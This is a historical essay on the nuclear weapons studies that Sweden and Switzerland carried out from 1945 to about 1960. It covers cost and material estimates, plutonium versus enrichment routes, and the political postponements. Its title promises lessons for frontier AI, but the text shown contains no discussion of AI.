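# What Sweden and Switzerland calculated before giving up nuclear weapons, and what it implies for restraint in frontier AI

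## Two neutral states and the materials of a bomb

Sweden and Switzerland were among the European states that considered building nuclear weapons after 1945 and decided against it. Both were neutral, with no nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and kept armed forces meant to hold off a much larger attacker. Over about twenty years, their officers, physicists and engineers worked out the uranium, reactors, staff, time and money a national arsenal would require. Sweden then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, and Switzerland followed in November 1969.

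### What each state feared

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander of the Swedish armed forces, through a representative, asked the four-month-old Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA) for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. The historian Thomas Jonter's study of FOA's declassified files, *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), found that protection against such weapons was the main aim at first, but that there was interest in making them from the start. The two aims were hard to separate. In 1950 Torsten Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, estimated that the United States probably had about 400 atomic bombs and that the Soviet Union might have as many within two to four years, and he urged preparations for attacks on Sweden. Three years later his colleague Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist, argued that even a few light weapons in Swedish hands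 would make an attack on the country far more difficult. In 1954 Supreme Commander Nils Swedlund publicly argued for Swedish nuclear weapons. According to Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), he wanted them chiefly for use against an invasion and only secondarily as a deterrent.

Neutrality also meant that Sweden would have to make its own nuclear weapons. In 1962, a group preparing the Supreme Commander's plans rejected importing them because dependence on a foreign supplier would seriously limit Sweden's non-alignment. The Swedish estimates therefore cover mines and reactors as much as explosives.

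Switzerland's first push came even sooner. On 15 August 1945, Colonel Hans Frick wrote to Karl Kobelt, the minister in charge of the Military Department, asking for an immediate study of atomic weapons for national defence. Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* opens its history of the project with this letter. According to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019), the army feared a communist invasion or a Soviet nuclear attack, and anti-communism peaked after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Military planners and officials who studied the question of nuclear arms in 1957 wrote that without them Switzerland would be a "military vacuum" in the middle of Europe, and that an attacker from the east would direct its full force at the weakest point.

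Swiss officials' uncertainty about whether West Germany would arm itself with nuclear weapons also slowed their decision, according to *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), an account drawn from government files. In October 1958 Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that the Swiss army would get nuclear weapons only if the three existing nuclear powers could no longer keep their monopoly, which made the Swiss position a hedge against the bomb spreading to many states.

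The military danger is harder to judge. Stussi-Lauterburg cites Jan Sejna, a Czechoslovak general who defected to the West in 1968 and described a Warsaw Pact plan, in force from 1963, to attack Switzerland as soon as a war broke out. This is one defector's testimony, and the Swiss planners of 1963 knew of no such plan.

Bindschedler had argued in the 1957 study that a state could have nuclear weapons and still be neutral, and that it had the right, and even the duty, to acquire them if nothing else could defend its territory. The Soviet leadership disagreed. When the Swiss government declared in July 1958 that its army should have the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones, the Soviet minister Anastas Mikoyan told the Swiss ambassador that this was the end of Swiss neutrality. Cerutti thinks the government had overlooked that other states would not treat a nuclear purchase like the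 purchase of a tank, whatever the law allowed.

### Two ways to the core of a weapon

A fission bomb needs several kilograms of a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to sustain a very fast chain reaction. The two materials used are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and most of the industrial effort in a first weapons programme goes into obtaining one of them.

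Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass, a process called enrichment. In 1955 FOA compared two methods: gas diffusion, which forces a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers again and again, and electromagnetic separation, which bends beams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field. Swiss planners later took an interest in centrifuges.

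Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and engineers then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than sorting nearly identical atoms, but the fuel is dangerously radioactive. In 1954, Rydberg and Sten Mogensen sketched a Swedish separation plant that would have sat in a huge rock cavern, with the process running along a trench about 150 metres long.

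Magnusson estimated in 1955 that one bomb would need about 6 kilograms of plutonium or 36 of uranium-235. FOA preferred plutonium in study after study, largely because it judged an enrichment plant too expensive. Swiss staff officers, however, concluded in 1963 that uranium would be much cheaper.

A state that chooses plutonium must also choose a reactor to make it in. Neutrons split uranium-235 more readily when they move slowly, so most reactors contain a moderator, a substance that slows them down. Ordinary water does this well but also absorbs many neutrons, so a reactor that uses it needs enriched fuel to keep running. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, which needs refining but not enrichment. Graphite also works, and FOA's 1948 study was based on a graphite reactor. By 1953 the Swedes had switched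 to heavy water, partly because it reduced the amount of nuclear material they needed.

Enriched uranium came from the United States, which required buyers to accept inspection and not use it for weapons. Sweden had large, low-grade uranium deposits of its own, and Jonter explains its choice of natural uranium and heavy water as a bid for self-sufficiency. Sweden still needed "inspection-free" heavy water, as its planners called it, which no supplier would have the right to check for peaceful use. They looked to Norway or to a plant of their own. Switzerland started from a weaker position on uranium. In 1954 it bought ten tonnes from Belgium, with British and American consent, and half went to the army.

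### One reactor for two purposes

A reactor fuelled with natural uranium produces heat and plutonium at the same time. As early as December 1945, Gustaf Ljunggren, head of chemistry at FOA, proposed that Sweden build a civilian nuclear energy programme and get weapons as a by-product, the opposite of what the Americans had done. Magnusson argued in 1955 that this also made financial sense, because most of the money, plant and experience would still be of use to the civilian programme if Sweden decided against weapons, and reactors could burn any plutonium already made. Paul Chaudet, Kobelt's successor at the Swiss Military Department, told his fellow ministers in 1956 that military use in Switzerland depended closely on civilian progress, the reverse of the order in the great powers.

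Producing power and producing weapons plutonium place conflicting demands on a reactor, however. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into plutonium-240, which can start the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. In 1957 Magnusson set a ceiling of 2 per cent for plutonium-240. A weapons producer must therefore change the fuel often, while a power company wants to leave it in. The Swedish reactor company AB Atomenergi (AE) concluded in January 1958 that a reactor built only for weapons plutonium would be technically and economically better than one that served both purposes. A shared reactor spared a country the expense of two programmes, but it also made the weapon depend on civilian decisions about fuel and timing, which engineers and ministers could make for reasons unrelated to defence.

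### What "tactical" meant

Most of the weapons under discussion were "tactical" weapons, which officers meant to use against invading forces on or near the battlefield. "Strategic" weapons threaten the enemy's homeland. The device FOA was considering in 1955 would have weighed only about 100 kilograms and could have been carried by a missile or torpedo, or fired from a gun.

In practice, the distinction between tactical and strategic weapons was not firm. The Swedish aircraft maker Saab worked until 1957 on a bomber able to drop heavy nuclear bombs on Soviet territory, and that same year the Swiss air force commander, Etienne Primault, mused about aircraft that could carry them to Moscow. Even weapons classed as tactical could be large. In May 1964, Swiss planners wanted aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Jean Rossel, a physicist at Neuchâtel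 who opposed the project, called the distinction a deception and asked whether such a defence would not save the soil by sacrificing most of the population. His objection is especially strong for a small, crowded country, which may well have to explode such weapons on its own territory to stop an invader. Louis de Montmollin, chief of the Swiss General Staff, had acknowledged this danger in 1957, when he said the army would in some cases have to use nuclear weapons even at the risk of considerable harm to civilians.

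### Who ordered, made and judged the studies

Sweden's Supreme Commander could assign research to FOA, and he ordered several of the main studies. FOA did most of the technical work. AE, a government-controlled company founded in 1947, developed civilian reactors and uranium production. FOA and AE shared results under an agreement of December 1949. An Atomic Committee of ten experts advised the government, which put proposals to parliament. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, in office from 1946 to 1969, was the central political figure.

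These bodies drew on the same few people. Sigvard Eklund, who had earlier worked at FOA, wrote its 1953 study while he was head of research at AE, and the panel that reviewed it came from AE and the Atomic Committee. Jonter attributes this overlap to a shortage of experts and rejects the suspicion that the military had captured the civilian programme. The reviewers disputed some of Eklund's judgements, including his preference for plutonium if production were to grow large, but few people outside this circle could check the Swedish figures.

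The Swiss studies came from commissions and staff officers. Paul Scherrer, a physicist at the federal technical university in Zurich, chaired the Study Commission on Atomic Energy, set up in November 1945. Kobelt instructed the commission to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb" in confidential guidelines of 5 February 1946, but told parliament that year that the government planned no nuclear armament. In 1957 de Montmollin convened a smaller secret commission of officers, civilian officials and the director of the company Reaktor AG. Private industry had a larger part in the Swiss reactor programme from early on. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bau und Betrieb eines Kernreaktors* (1954) records the appointment of Scherrer and three others to negotiate with industry.

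Only the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, could authorise steps towards a weapon, and in 1960 it refused to let the General Staff approach foreign sellers. Parliament controlled the money, and citizens could force a national vote by collecting signatures, which opponents of the bomb did twice.

### The treaty of 1968 and the idea of an option

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. A state that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to make or otherwise acquire them, and to accept international inspection of its civilian nuclear material. It could keep its reactors and its scientists. Signing was a political commitment, which ratification made legally binding. The difference mattered for Switzerland, which ratified more than seven years after signing. Because the treaty did not forbid knowledge, a member could remain a threshold state, which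 has no nuclear weapons but has the expertise and industry to build them fairly quickly. Swiss officers worked toward threshold status into the 1980s.

The American political scientist Stephen Meyer, whose scheme Jonter adopts, estimated that a country with no nuclear industry would need up to six years to build a first weapon, one with a modest industry two to three years, and one with an advanced industry at most two. Much of what Sweden and Switzerland spent went towards shortening that time without committing them to building a weapon.

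Such a position is an option, meaning the ability to do something later without having to do it. A builder has an option if he pays a landowner to keep a plot off the market for a year. The yearly payment is the carrying cost, and the price of the land, due only if he decides to buy, is the exercise cost. For a state with a nuclear option, the carrying cost consists of laboratories, salaries and perhaps stocks of material. The exercise cost consists of the reactor, the reprocessing plant, the weapons and the aircraft to deliver them, together with political penalties such as an export embargo by a great power. A state can accept a higher carrying cost in return for a lower exercise cost, or the reverse. In 1965 Swedish commanders proposed storing heavy water and doing design work in advance, which would have cost more each year but shortened the delay after a decision to build weapons.

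Swedish politicians used the term "freedom of action" for their policy of postponing the decision while keeping both choices open. Waiting is worth the expense when important news may still arrive, such as a disarmament agreement between the superpowers or, for the Swiss, a German bomb. It loses its value if the country's ability to build a bomb declines in the meantime, for instance because specialists leave or civilian reactors come to depend on fuel subject to inspection.

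The Swedish dates below come from Jonter, and most of the Swiss dates come from Stussi-Lauterburg. The date of the 1963 vote comes from the Bundesamt für Statistik's *Volksinitiative «Entscheidungsrecht des Volkes über die Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen»*.

| Year | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | FOA begins nuclear weapons research (August) | Study Commission on Atomic Energy formed (November) |
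| 1946 | | Kobelt's secret guidelines (5 February) |
| 1948 | FOA's first study of a Swedish weapon | |
| 1953 | Second study, by Eklund | |
| 1955 | Third study, by Magnusson | |
| 1957 | Fourth study begins (May) | De Montmollin's commission meets (from March) |
| 1958 | Parliament permits only research on protection (July) | Federal Council declares for nuclear arms in principle (11 July) and orders further study (23 December) |
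| 1962 | Report of the nuclear device group (February) | Voters reject a ban on nuclear arms (1 April) |
| 1963 | | Voters reject a compulsory referendum on nuclear arms (26 May); MAP report on home production (15 November) |
| 1964 | | Federal Council limits further work to one specialist (5 June) |
| 1965 | FOA's fifth and last study | |
| 1966 | Parliament backs the refusal of FOA's new research plan | |
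| 1968 | Parliament rules out acquisition; government signs the treaty (19 August) | |
| 1969 | | Government signs the treaty (27 November) |
| 1970 | Ratification (9 January) | |
| 1977 | | Ratification (9 March) |
| 1988 | | End of the working committee on nuclear questions |

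## Sweden's first estimates, 1945–1955

In February 1948 the Chief of the Defence Staff asked FOA how the armed forces could use nuclear energy, how long it would take Sweden to build nuclear weapons, and how much they would cost. FOA's researchers answered within three months. They had the Smyth report, an American account of the bomb project published soon after Hiroshima, but the United States kept most of the project's methods and costs secret.

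### 1948: a kilogram of plutonium a day

The researchers, including Eklund, planned a large graphite reactor running on natural uranium. They expected it to produce about 1 kilogram of plutonium a day, which they thought was enough for 5 to 10 devices a year. Before building it, Sweden would have to run a small experimental reactor and perhaps an intermediate one. The programme would take at least eight years, mostly because of the time needed to produce the uranium. FOA estimated two years to set up mining and production, five to ten years to produce 500 to 1,000 tons of uranium at 100 tons a year, and one year to make the bombs.

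FOA put the cost at 450 million kronor, excluding a build-up period of three to four years. Jonter elsewhere gives the 1948 figure as 50 million kronor a year; the two agree if the spending ran for nine years. Either sum far exceeded the 1.21 million kronor that the government had earmarked for FOA's nuclear energy research in 1946/47. FOA assumed that Sweden would have the staff it needed. In mid-1946 its physics department had counted 54 researchers on nuclear weapons work, half of them outside FOA.

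FOA also knew very little about how much plutonium a bomb needed. A kilogram a day comes to 365 kilograms a year, so 5 to 10 devices would have used roughly 35 to 70 kilograms each. In 1950 Magnusson thought that an American bomb held between 10 and 50 kilograms, and probably between 15 and 30. At the 6 kilograms he gave in 1955, the 1948 reactor could have supplied about 60 devices a year. The 450 million kronor would therefore have paid for a plant six to twelve times too large for the arsenal FOA had in mind. FOA could not check the Swedish cost estimates against American spending either, because, as Magnusson complained in 1950, reliable cost figures were lacking and there were several ways of calculating them.

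Money for further work was short over the next few years. The government turned down FOA's request for a larger grant in 1950/51. For 1952/53 it added 500,000 kronor of the 2.4 million FOA had asked for, citing the state of the nation's finances. FOA's physicists planned to do very little basic research on bomb design because they had to spend their time on instruments for measuring radioactivity.

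### 1953: Eklund's two schemes

Rydberg called for a new study at the start of 1953. Weapons had become lighter since 1948, and he expected advances in nuclear energy to have made them cheaper to produce. Eklund finished the study in March. He kept plutonium as the bomb material but replaced graphite with heavy water as the moderator. According to *The Development of a Latent Capability to Produce Nuclear Weapons, 1945–59*, he assumed 11 kilograms of plutonium per device.

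As far as anyone in Sweden knew, no country had built a heavy-water reactor of more than 75 megawatts, so Eklund estimated the cost of one scheme with a single reactor of that size and another with two. A single reactor would supply 1 to 3 devices a year, at a one-time cost of 240 million kronor plus 26 million a year. It could be ready by 1960 if work began in the fiscal year 1954/55. Two reactors would supply 3 to 5 devices a year, at a one-time cost of 378 million kronor plus 41 million a year, with the second reactor ready in 1963. (Jonter's text at one point gives the larger output for "Alternative 1", but his table of materials shows that this alternative had one reactor.) Eklund thought the project would need at least 500 people, a fifth of them with university degrees.

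Eklund's material requirements looked manageable. Each reactor needed 5 to 20 tons of uranium to start and then 5 tons a year. AE expected to produce 5 tons a year soon and perhaps twice that a few years later. Heavy water was a bigger worry, at 10 to 40 tons per reactor. Norway produced 7 tons a year and might reach 15. On that basis, Eklund calculated that Norwegian deliveries could fill one reactor in three years and two in six, even if each needed 40 tons. Sweden would then have taken almost nine-tenths of the enlarged Norwegian output, and Norway was not obliged to sell. Eklund suggested that Sweden might do better to make its own heavy water, although this would probably cost more and take longer.

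The reviewers from AE and the Atomic Committee also wanted Swedish heavy water. They worried about what the rest of society would lose if so many qualified researchers went into one project, and they favoured postponing the military programme for a few years. Their doubts about plutonium for large-scale production led AE to seek a cost estimate for a gas diffusion plant. Jonter found in AE's archives that the company ordered the estimate that same March and that an outside engineering body, Svenska Ångpanneföreningen, did most of the calculations.

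### The uranium requirement a year later

Eklund's uranium figures were out of date after about a year. On 26 April 1954, Magnusson briefed the defence command on the prospects for a Swedish bomb. His comparison with the previous spring, which Jonter reproduces, showed how much the requirements for the same number of weapons had changed.

| For 3–5 devices a year | May 1953 | April 1954 |
|---|---|---|
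| Reactor output | 150 MW | 170 MW |
| Plutonium per year | 55 kg | 55 kg |
| Uranium to start | 10–40 tons | 100–160 tons |
| Uranium per year | 10 tons | 35–40 tons |
| Heavy water to start | 20–80 tons | 30–40 tons |

AE hoped to produce 10 tons of uranium a year. At that rate, Sweden would have needed 10 to 16 years to collect the first load for the reactors. After that, the reactors would have used up to four times AE's output each year.

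The estimates probably differ because of how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Eklund's figures imply about 5.5 kilograms of plutonium from each ton of uranium, and Magnusson's about 1.5. A ton of natural uranium contains only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and splitting one uranium-235 atom yields at most about one atom of plutonium. To get 5.5 kilograms, operators would have had to leave the fuel in until most of the uranium-235 was gone, which is far too long for weapons plutonium. Weapons plutonium requires short stays, so producing it takes a lot of uranium.

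Magnusson told the commanders that the extra reactors need not raise costs much. He wanted AE's next reactor, at Studsvik on the Baltic coast, by early 1958 instead of 1959, and he recommended buying the heavy water from Norway in 1957. Norwegian heavy water cost 1 million kronor a ton, while a Swedish works at Ljungaverk could make it for 1.5 million. For the 30 to 40 tons he now wanted, independence from Norway would have cost an extra 15 to 20 million kronor.

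In January 1954 Rydberg and Mogensen estimated that an underground chemical plant to separate 65 to 130 kilograms of plutonium a year would cost 22.8 million kronor to build and 7.6 million a year to run. The building cost was less than a tenth of Eklund's one-off cost for a single reactor scheme, and the plant would have handled more plutonium than either of his schemes would have produced.

### 1955: three routes compared

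Magnusson completed the third study on 25 November 1955, with help from FOA, AE and the universities. He had much better data than Eklund because the United States had released previously secret information at a conference in Geneva that summer. The release was part of "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of nuclear assistance to friendly countries. It included calculations of critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium or plutonium that will sustain a chain reaction.

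Until then FOA had expected a bomb to need at least 10 kilograms of plutonium or 18 of uranium-235. After Geneva, Magnusson changed these figures to 6 and 36. Five devices a year would now take 30 kilograms of plutonium instead of the 55 in the plans of 1953 and 1954, so a smaller reactor programme could in principle supply the same arsenal. For the same number of weapons, an enrichment plant now had to produce six times as much bomb material by weight as a reactor, up from less than twice as much.

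Magnusson then costed plutonium against both methods of enrichment, here in millions of kronor.

| Route | Devices per year | Uranium to start | Uranium per year | Investment | Annual cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 3 | 45–65 tons | 22 tons | 250 | 30 | 600–700 |
| Gas diffusion | 3 | 1 ton | 25 tons | 275 | 60 | 600–700 |
| Electromagnetic | 3 | 1 ton | 90 tons | 1,200 | 200 | 2,000 |
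| Plutonium | 5 | 70–100 tons | 35 tons | 350 | 45 | 800–900 |
| Gas diffusion | 5 | 1 ton | 45 tons | 410 | 90 | 900–1,000 |

The plutonium route also needed 30 tons of heavy water to make three devices a year, or 50 tons to make five. Jonter's tables list heavy water for the enrichment routes too, 30 tons in one table and 1 ton in the other. These entries are probably mistakes, because neither enrichment process uses a moderator.

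Electromagnetic separation was far too expensive. Gas diffusion was a closer rival to plutonium than FOA's steady preference for plutonium might suggest. A diffusion plant would have cost only 10 per cent more to build than a plutonium plant at three devices a year and 17 per cent more at five, and it needed almost no initial stock of uranium, which Sweden lacked. But it would have cost twice as much to run, and this decided the matter. Over ten years at three devices a year, plutonium came to 550 million kronor and gas diffusion to 875 million. Plutonium would probably still be cheaper if the estimates were somewhat wrong, but Sweden had never built either kind of plant, and Swiss officers later ranked enriched uranium above plutonium.

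The uranium requirement in the plutonium figures is puzzling. It was 35 tons a year for five devices, or 7 tons each, about the same as the 7 to 8 tons estimated in April 1954, when each device was supposed to contain almost twice as much plutonium. Magnusson may have assumed that the uranium would spend even less time in the reactor and so yield less plutonium per ton. He may also have used some reactor figures from before Geneva without reworking them, in which case the plutonium route was cheaper than he thought.

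He expected the first weapons in eight to ten years, or about two years sooner if Sweden hurried. To meet this schedule, he wanted FOA to start more intensive design work at once and AE to produce more uranium. He also wanted to know whether the United States would sell uranium and heavy water without restrictions on their use. If not, Sweden would quickly have to start making both.

### The cost of one device

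Eklund and Magnusson both separated one-off costs from annual ones, which makes it possible to calculate the cost per device. If the plant ran at its planned rate for ten years, with no inflation, interest or resale value, the state would have paid 378 million kronor in one-off costs for Eklund's two-reactor scheme, plus 41 million in each of the ten years. The total is 788 million, or just under 16 million for each of 50 devices.

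| Plan | Devices in ten years | Total (million kronor) | Per device (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953, one reactor | 10–30 | 500 | 17–50 |
| 1953, two reactors | 30–50 | 788 | 16–26 |
| 1955, plutonium, 3 a year | 30 | 550 | 18 |
| 1955, plutonium, 5 a year | 50 | 800 | 16 |
| 1955, gas diffusion, 5 a year | 50 | 1,310 | 26 |

At five devices a year, the estimated cost hardly changed between 1953 and 1955, even though the plutonium thought necessary for each device had fallen by almost half. The larger uranium requirement probably offset much of the saving. Magnusson's figures were more useful mainly because they were more precise. Under the 1953 estimate, a single reactor might produce one device a year or three, so the cost of each varied by a factor of three.

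Producing more devices lowered the cost of each one. Under the 1955 plan, going from three to five devices a year added 100 million kronor of investment and 15 million a year, or 12.5 million kronor for each of the 20 extra devices over ten years. This mattered once planners were thinking in terms of a hundred weapons, as they were in 1962. Closing the five-a-year plant after three years would have raised the cost to about 32 million kronor for each of its 15 devices. These figures cover production only, not the aircraft or missiles needed to carry the weapons.

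### Spending that civilian power could recover

So much of the money had to be spent at the start that a government still unsure about the weapons might well hesitate to commit it. Magnusson answered that civilian power could use "the major part" of it, though he gave no percentage in the passage that Jonter quotes. If, for illustration, 60 per cent of the 350 million kronor for the larger plutonium programme had a civilian use, a government that cancelled just as the plant was finished would lose 140 million. Civilian use would thus reduce the loss from cancelling, but it would offset much less of the cost for a government that went ahead, because a plant making weapons plutonium could not give the power programme its full value.

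There was good evidence for the claim in 1955. Jonter's work on AE shows that the company meant to produce uranium, build reactors and set up a reprocessing plant whether or not Sweden made weapons. It wanted to use the recovered plutonium as reactor fuel. A gas diffusion plant had no similar civilian use, since the Swedish reactors were to run on natural uranium. The prospect of civilian use therefore made the case for plutonium stronger than the table of costs shows.

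However, the savings depended on one reactor serving both purposes. The weapons-only reactor that AE recommended in 1958 was the kind of plant a power company would have least use for. The best reactor for weapons was therefore not the one whose cost Sweden could most easily recover, and Magnusson's argument applied fully only to the latter.

Magnusson also counted on the two programmes sharing scarce specialists, but FOA and AE were not sharing them well. AE responded coolly when FOA proposed much closer cooperation in nuclear chemistry in April 1955 to avoid duplicating work. Secrecy hindered cooperation, as did rivalry between FOA's researchers, who were interested in weapons, and AE's engineers, who wanted electricity and heat. Until the mid-1950s neither organisation knew how far the other had got with plutonium. Rydberg later said that FOA had separated a trace of it in 1954 from fuel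 borrowed from Norway, while AE's chemists Erik Haeffner and Thor-Ulf Sjöborg produced their first visible amount in 1955.

Later events only partly supported Magnusson's argument, which had counted on both the plant and the training keeping their value. The training kept its value much better. American uranium became so cheap that a Swedish inquiry in 1959 expected domestic uranium to cost 70 per cent more than imports, and in 1970 Sweden abandoned heavy-water power reactors without ever starting the large one it had built at Marviken. But the reactor physicist Karl-Erik Larsson thought that Swedish engineers' experience with heavy water had helped them make a quick start on the reactors that replaced it.

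### Could Sweden have built a bomb in 1955?

Jonter argues that by the end of 1955 Sweden had a "latent capability", a term he takes from Meyer. It means that a state could start a programme to produce at least one device a year, on average, for several years, even if it has not begun the programme and has no plans for a missile or aircraft. Meyer dated the Swedish capability to 1957, but he relied on work by Jerome Garris, who had used only open sources. Jonter used FOA's files, which showed that FOA knew the production steps, had a rough idea of the money and staff they required, and considered a weapon technically possible if it could get the plutonium. Sweden also had a pilot plant for uranium, large deposits of ore and its first research reactor, which had been operating since 1954.

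The condition about plutonium was hard to meet. The visible amount that Haeffner and Sjöborg separated in 1955 weighed 1.5 milligrams, and one bomb needed 6 kilograms, four million times as much. The research reactor used uranium on loan from France and heavy water from Norway, and it eventually reached 1 megawatt. At the production rate FOA assumed in 1953, a reactor of that size would have taken about 16 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

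Jonter also concedes that even on the accelerated timetable, which he puts at six years, Sweden would fall into Meyer's slowest group, the countries with no nuclear industry. He replies that Sweden knew far more than such countries and could have beaten six years if it had concentrated everything on the bomb. That is plausible, but it sets aside the timetable of the same 1955 study he relies on for his date. His date is sound if "capability" means knowing enough to begin, but it would be misleading to take it as a sign that Sweden was close to a weapon. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that by 1968 the country could have produced nuclear weapons "within a few years". Magnusson had allowed eight to ten years, and it took thirteen more years of research and reactor building to shorten the wait to that point.

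## Sweden postpones the decision, 1956–1960

Until the mid-1950s, only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed FOA's estimates. The air force commander, Bengt Nordenskiöld, called publicly for Swedish nuclear weapons in 1952. In April 1954, Magnusson told the defence command that Sweden would sooner or later have to consider making them. The serious public debate began only later that year, when Swedlund argued for them in the Supreme Commander's official defence plan as a means of defending Sweden's non-alignment.

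### The Social Democrats divide

Swedlund's plan forced the parties to take sides. By 1955, according to Jonter, the Conservatives wanted nuclear weapons, the Liberals were fairly open to them but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had no position. Leading members of Erlander's party, the Social Democrats, disagreed, and its pacifist wing opposed any expansion of the armed forces. The Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson, belonged to that wing and later became the strongest opponent of the bomb.

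Erlander at first favoured acquiring nuclear weapons. He had studied physics and took advice on nuclear matters from an old friend, the Lund physicist Torsten Gustafson, who had sat on the panel that reviewed Eklund's 1953 study. Erlander hoped to settle the question inside his party before negotiating with the Liberals and Conservatives. The government first discussed it in November 1955, the month Magnusson completed FOA's third study, and the party board did so in February 1956.

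Erlander gave the board two reasons for delay. The government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements for making nuclear weapons. A Swedish decision to make them could also complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and would probably encourage other countries to follow. The board agreed to put off a final decision until 1958, though Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest. In the meantime, opponents could campaign for disarmament and supporters could continue technical preparations.

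The first reason was only partly true. Magnusson had just worked out a cost, a staff and a timetable, but FOA still had no finished design and no more than a trace of plutonium. His timetable nevertheless suggested that two years of political indecision need not delay the first weapon by two years, because the weapon was eight to ten years away and depended on reactors that AE meant to build anyway. The first reason would also weaken as FOA learned more, while the second could last as long as the superpowers kept negotiating.

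### The study of 1957

In May 1957 the Supreme Commander ordered a fourth study from FOA and wanted it by August because a political decision was approaching. It covered only plutonium weapons. Magnusson specified an output of 40 or 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about six or thirteen devices at 6 kilograms each, and left the type of reactor open. FOA planned a general estimate by the end of the year and a detailed one, with outline designs, by June 1958.

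FOA finished the first part of the general estimate on 21 August. Its researchers needed a few grams of plutonium that year to begin experiments, and half a kilogram a week from mid-1961. This early plutonium did not have to be weapons-grade, and they could reuse it because the experiments did not consume it. By 1963 at the latest, they would need 10 kilograms of weapons-grade material. They expected staff to peak in 1962/63 at 387, including 246 researchers. In November the government allowed FOA to acquire 10 grams of plutonium from abroad.

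AE's engineers were less optimistic about the dates. In January 1958 they estimated that production of weapons plutonium could start in 1965. They calculated that a reactor making 40 kilograms of plutonium a year would use 60 to 70 tons of uranium annually. That was about 10 tons per device, compared with 7 tons in Magnusson's 1955 plan. The likely reason for the difference is Magnusson's limit of 2 per cent on plutonium-240, which meant the fuel could stay in the reactor only briefly.

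### Two programmes for parliament

On 4 July 1958 FOA completed two research programmes, one for each answer parliament might give.

| | Device programme | Protection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To design a Swedish weapon | To learn how an attacker's weapons work and how to withstand them |
| Cost | About 120 million kronor, 1959–65 | About 100 million kronor |
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Plutonium | 10 kg by 1965 | Some, not necessarily weapons-grade |
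| Result | Prototype in 1966 | Information for defence plans, tactics and equipment |

The dates in the device programme assumed a decision by July 1959. The plutonium would arrive two years later than FOA had wanted in 1957, in line with AE's forecast. FOA had also learned that suppliers would provide plutonium only as a chemical compound, so its own researchers would have to turn it into metal.

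The two programmes differed by 20 million kronor and 112 people, but becoming a nuclear power would have cost more than that, because both budgets were for research. In 1955 Magnusson had estimated that producing three plutonium devices a year would require an investment of 250 million kronor. That was more than twice the entire cost of the device programme, so neither budget can have included the plant needed to produce an arsenal.

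The protection programme was also more than the device programme without the bomb. Its researchers were to help the armed forces judge how an attacker would use nuclear weapons, draw up operational plans, and design tanks and fortifications. Sweden would have needed much of this even with a bomb of its own. Choosing to design a weapon would have added somewhere between 20 million and 120 million kronor to the cost of protection. The lower figure assumes that the device programme already covered all the protection work, and the higher that it covered none, so that Sweden would have had to pay for both programmes in full.

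The comparison does show that a refusal would save little research money. Parliament could turn down the weapon and still spend five-sixths as much and employ seven-tenths as many people. Some of that work would also be useful if Sweden later decided to build the bomb. In 1956 and 1957, for example, FOA set off conventional explosives to study blast. The largest charge was 36 tons, about one 550th of a 20-kiloton bomb. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, and the cube root of 550 is about 8, so a 20-kiloton bomb would produce the same pressure about eight times as far away. Such measurements could help an engineer design a shelter or an officer decide how powerful a Swedish bomb should be.

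### The vote of July 1958

In 1955 a defence committee had recommended waiting, but in his 1957 plan the Supreme Commander again called for nuclear weapons. The government's bill drew on both documents and followed the committee's recommendation. Parliament approved the protection programme and rejected the device programme, and the bill required a new parliamentary decision before any research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that it was too early to decide. The Conservatives said they favoured tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a final decision.

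In the bill, ministers justified the delay by saying that research had not reached the technical level needed for a decision. Yet Jonter explains that FOA had drawn up two programmes because its research had reached that level. Both claims are defensible, because FOA knew enough for parliament to decide whether to begin designing a weapon, but not enough to build one. In the debate that followed, supporters of postponement pointed mainly to international developments. They argued that Sweden would lose little time if it continued protection research and watched how the nuclear powers behaved.

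Freedom of action could work only if preparations continued while Sweden waited, and some did. In 1959 FOA opened a plutonium laboratory at Ursvik, outside Stockholm, with a vacuum furnace for casting plutonium metal. But FOA's researchers thought that parliament had defined protection too narrowly for them to keep a later decision to build weapons feasible.

### The party committee's report of 1959

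The Social Democrats remained divided after the vote. In December 1958 Erlander announced a party committee, which he chaired, and appointed members from both camps. In its report, finished a year later, the committee concluded that Sweden could put off the decision until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments should show whether the country could be safe without nuclear weapons. Sweden would have to decide on design research sooner, but not before 1963.

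The committee reasoned that permission to design a weapon would achieve little at first, because design work would require laboratory tests with weapons-grade material, which Sweden would not have until its civilian reactor programme had grown. The device programme allowed seven years from decision to prototype, so approval in 1963 would have meant a prototype in 1970. The committee's claim that Sweden would keep full freedom of action until 1963 therefore holds only if the shortage of plutonium, rather than unfinished design work, would have delayed a weapon.

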